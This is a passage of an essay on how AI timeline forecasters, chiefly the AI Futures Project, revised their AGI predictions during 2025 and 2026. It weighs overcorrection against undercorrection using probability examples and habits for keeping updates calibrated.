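The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland moved his date back in July 2025 because of corrections to the group's model and, it seems, METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presented a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed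 up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

The dates then moved the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo had assumed that AI would have to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace a company's programmers. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed but that better methods had made them "somewhat more confident".

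Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had implied less than a 4% chance of this by November. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Now all the authors thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

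The movement test needs probabilities, and Kokotajlo mostly gave dates, so it can't be applied directly to his changes. Augenblick and Rabin show that there is no similar limit on how much an expected value, such as an expected date, can swing. The test could instead use his probabilities for a fixed question, such as "Will AGI arrive before 2028?" He didn't publish all these figures, but suppose his answers were 45% in April 2025, 20% in January 2026 and 65% in November. The movement would be about 0.27, and his uncertainty would have fallen by only 0.02. But for a single series of forecasts starting at 45%, movement would have to reach almost 5 before the test could count strongly against him, so this record is far from failing.

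The size of the November change is also defensible. Someone who thought an event had a 4% chance, and then saw it happen, can multiply their probability for a related claim by up to 25. None of the authors needed a change nearly that large. Their increased confidence in August, just before an event that their model had made very unlikely, is harder to defend. Kokotajlo had been struck that three forecasting methods gave him almost the same date, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits in a note that the authors may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

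When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should reduce the group's uncertainty, someone replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily go up. That is the right standard, and in 2026 the uncertainty may well have gone up. A surprise like November's can mean that the world changed, that the model was always wrong, or both, and the authors could not say with confidence why their model had failed.

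### Signs of moving too far

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought these November updates were in the right direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. But he worried that some people were going "too far too fast" and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario rather than one possibility.

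He also repeated his earlier complaint that people who made a big update because of METR's report were correcting an old mistake. The two complaints are compatible. Suppose someone was at 10% in the summer when 30% was right, then moved to 80% in November when 45% was right. That person corrected one error and made another, and embarrassment about the first may have helped cause the second.

The November post shows how much a forecast can depend on a single observation. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate for November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date was later. A conversion story with one turning event relies on a single observation in the same way as the forecast based only on the November figure.

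METR's figure was uncertain, and people may adjust poorly for uncertainty. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A programmer who watches an agent fix one bug has weak evidence about AGI, so a reader has most reason to suspect overcorrection in cases like this.

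People also prefer a clean story to a spread of dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year because AGI might arrive at any time over several decades, which can put most of the probability after that year. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline. The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian* and other newspapers had made the change look bigger by comparing the group's old most likely year with a new median. The coverage also implied that the group had once been confident about 2027.

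The authors then did something similar. The full title of their November post says it looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", as though they had lost a belief and recovered it. The post itself is more careful, giving a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, but many more people will see the title than that range.

Converts have a reputation for zeal, and Isaac Deutscher thought ex-communists had merely reversed their old certainties. But in 2009 the Pew Research Center found that Americans who had changed religion were only modestly more devout than those who hadn't. Even this difference doesn't show that the converts overcorrected, because people who choose a religion would probably care about it more than people born into it.

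### Signs of not moving far enough

Many forecasters have made the opposite error about AI by underestimating it. In a 2022 tournament that Williams describes, a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

This alone doesn't prove bad forecasting, since about one in 43 events that a calibrated person puts at 2.3% will happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months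 would have done well. In March 2025 Todd had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Critics accused him of believing hype, but his predictions of what AI could do by the end of 2026 turned out to be too modest.

The record is less one-sided over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters who overestimated progress on benchmarks that year, though its author didn't think they should update much as a group. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. So anyone who made a big update toward early dates at the start of 2025 would have looked rash by the end of that year, but much less so by the end of 2026.

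These errors show that many doubters started too low and that large updates were therefore reasonable, but not where the updates should have stopped. Suppose two people each gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance and AGI by 2030 a 2% chance. The first was certain that AGI by 2030 would require such a medal by 2025, so the result should raise their estimate of AGI by 2030 to 87%. The second thought the medal was just three times as likely in a world where AGI was coming by 2030 as in one where it wasn't, so the result should raise their estimate only to about 6%. Both were equally surprised by the medal, and both could write that it changed their mind.

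### Right about the direction

Williams takes a middle position that he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that nothing mysterious about the human mind would stop a machine from matching it. He doesn't dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete or predict that progress is about to hit a wall. Still, he doubts that AI will transform the world within a few years, partly because such changes are rare and a claim that one is coming needs extraordinary evidence.

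He argues that the best skeptical arguments concern speed and scale. They are reasons to think that AI will improve itself more slowly than believers expect, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that society will take longer to change, but not that AI is heading in a different direction. Because none of these arguments is conclusive, he thinks skeptics must admit that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

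This position lets a recent convert concede that they were wrong about what AI would be able to do without also adopting the believers' dates. But being right about direction is a fairly low standard. Moving from 20% to 30% and from 20% to 95% are both in the same direction, and overcorrection depends on the distance. To settle how far to move, Williams and the people he disagrees with would need to say what they expect by which year.

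### Habits that limit the error

Dated probabilities make overcorrection much easier to detect, but only if the claim stays the same. Until August 2026, some members of the AI Futures Project were forecasting what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down, while others thought they were supposed to allow for a slowdown. They then agreed to assume that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible. This was a sensible clarification, but it makes the August and November forecasts harder to compare with earlier ones. If companies or governments slow down in 2027, it will also be hard to say whether the November forecast was right.

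A forecaster can also state in advance what would change their mind. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects Anthropic's forecast to be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027. It also identifies what could make that hard to judge, such as a company keeping its most powerful AI to itself. Ryan Greenblatt did something similar after GPT-5 came out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explained that very fast progress might by then have produced a model that could complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. Progress had been only about 50% faster than its historical rate, and he treated the absence of very large jumps as evidence too.

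Expected updates should average to zero, which provides a simple check. Suppose that before METR published its report, someone put AGI by 2030 at 20% and gave a doubling of Anthropic's pace a 30% chance. If they planned to raise their estimate to 40% after METR found a doubling, they should have planned to lower it to about 11% if METR didn't find one. If someone can't name any result that would lower their estimate, it is probably already too low. Carlsmith once heard a worried researcher say that he would accept evidence for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, which breaks the same rule.

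Converts should also keep a list of the objections they used to find convincing, and note what has happened to each. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) offers a start. In September the writer Ramez Naam had argued that an intelligence explosion wasn't imminent because AI could automate only short pieces of research, each improvement in AI would add less speed than the last, further progress would need exponentially more computing power and money, and progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report badly weakens the last objection but does much less to the other three. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated, find that each further step has cost more than the one before. A skeptic whom METR converted in November would therefore have had good reason to drop only the objection about acceleration.
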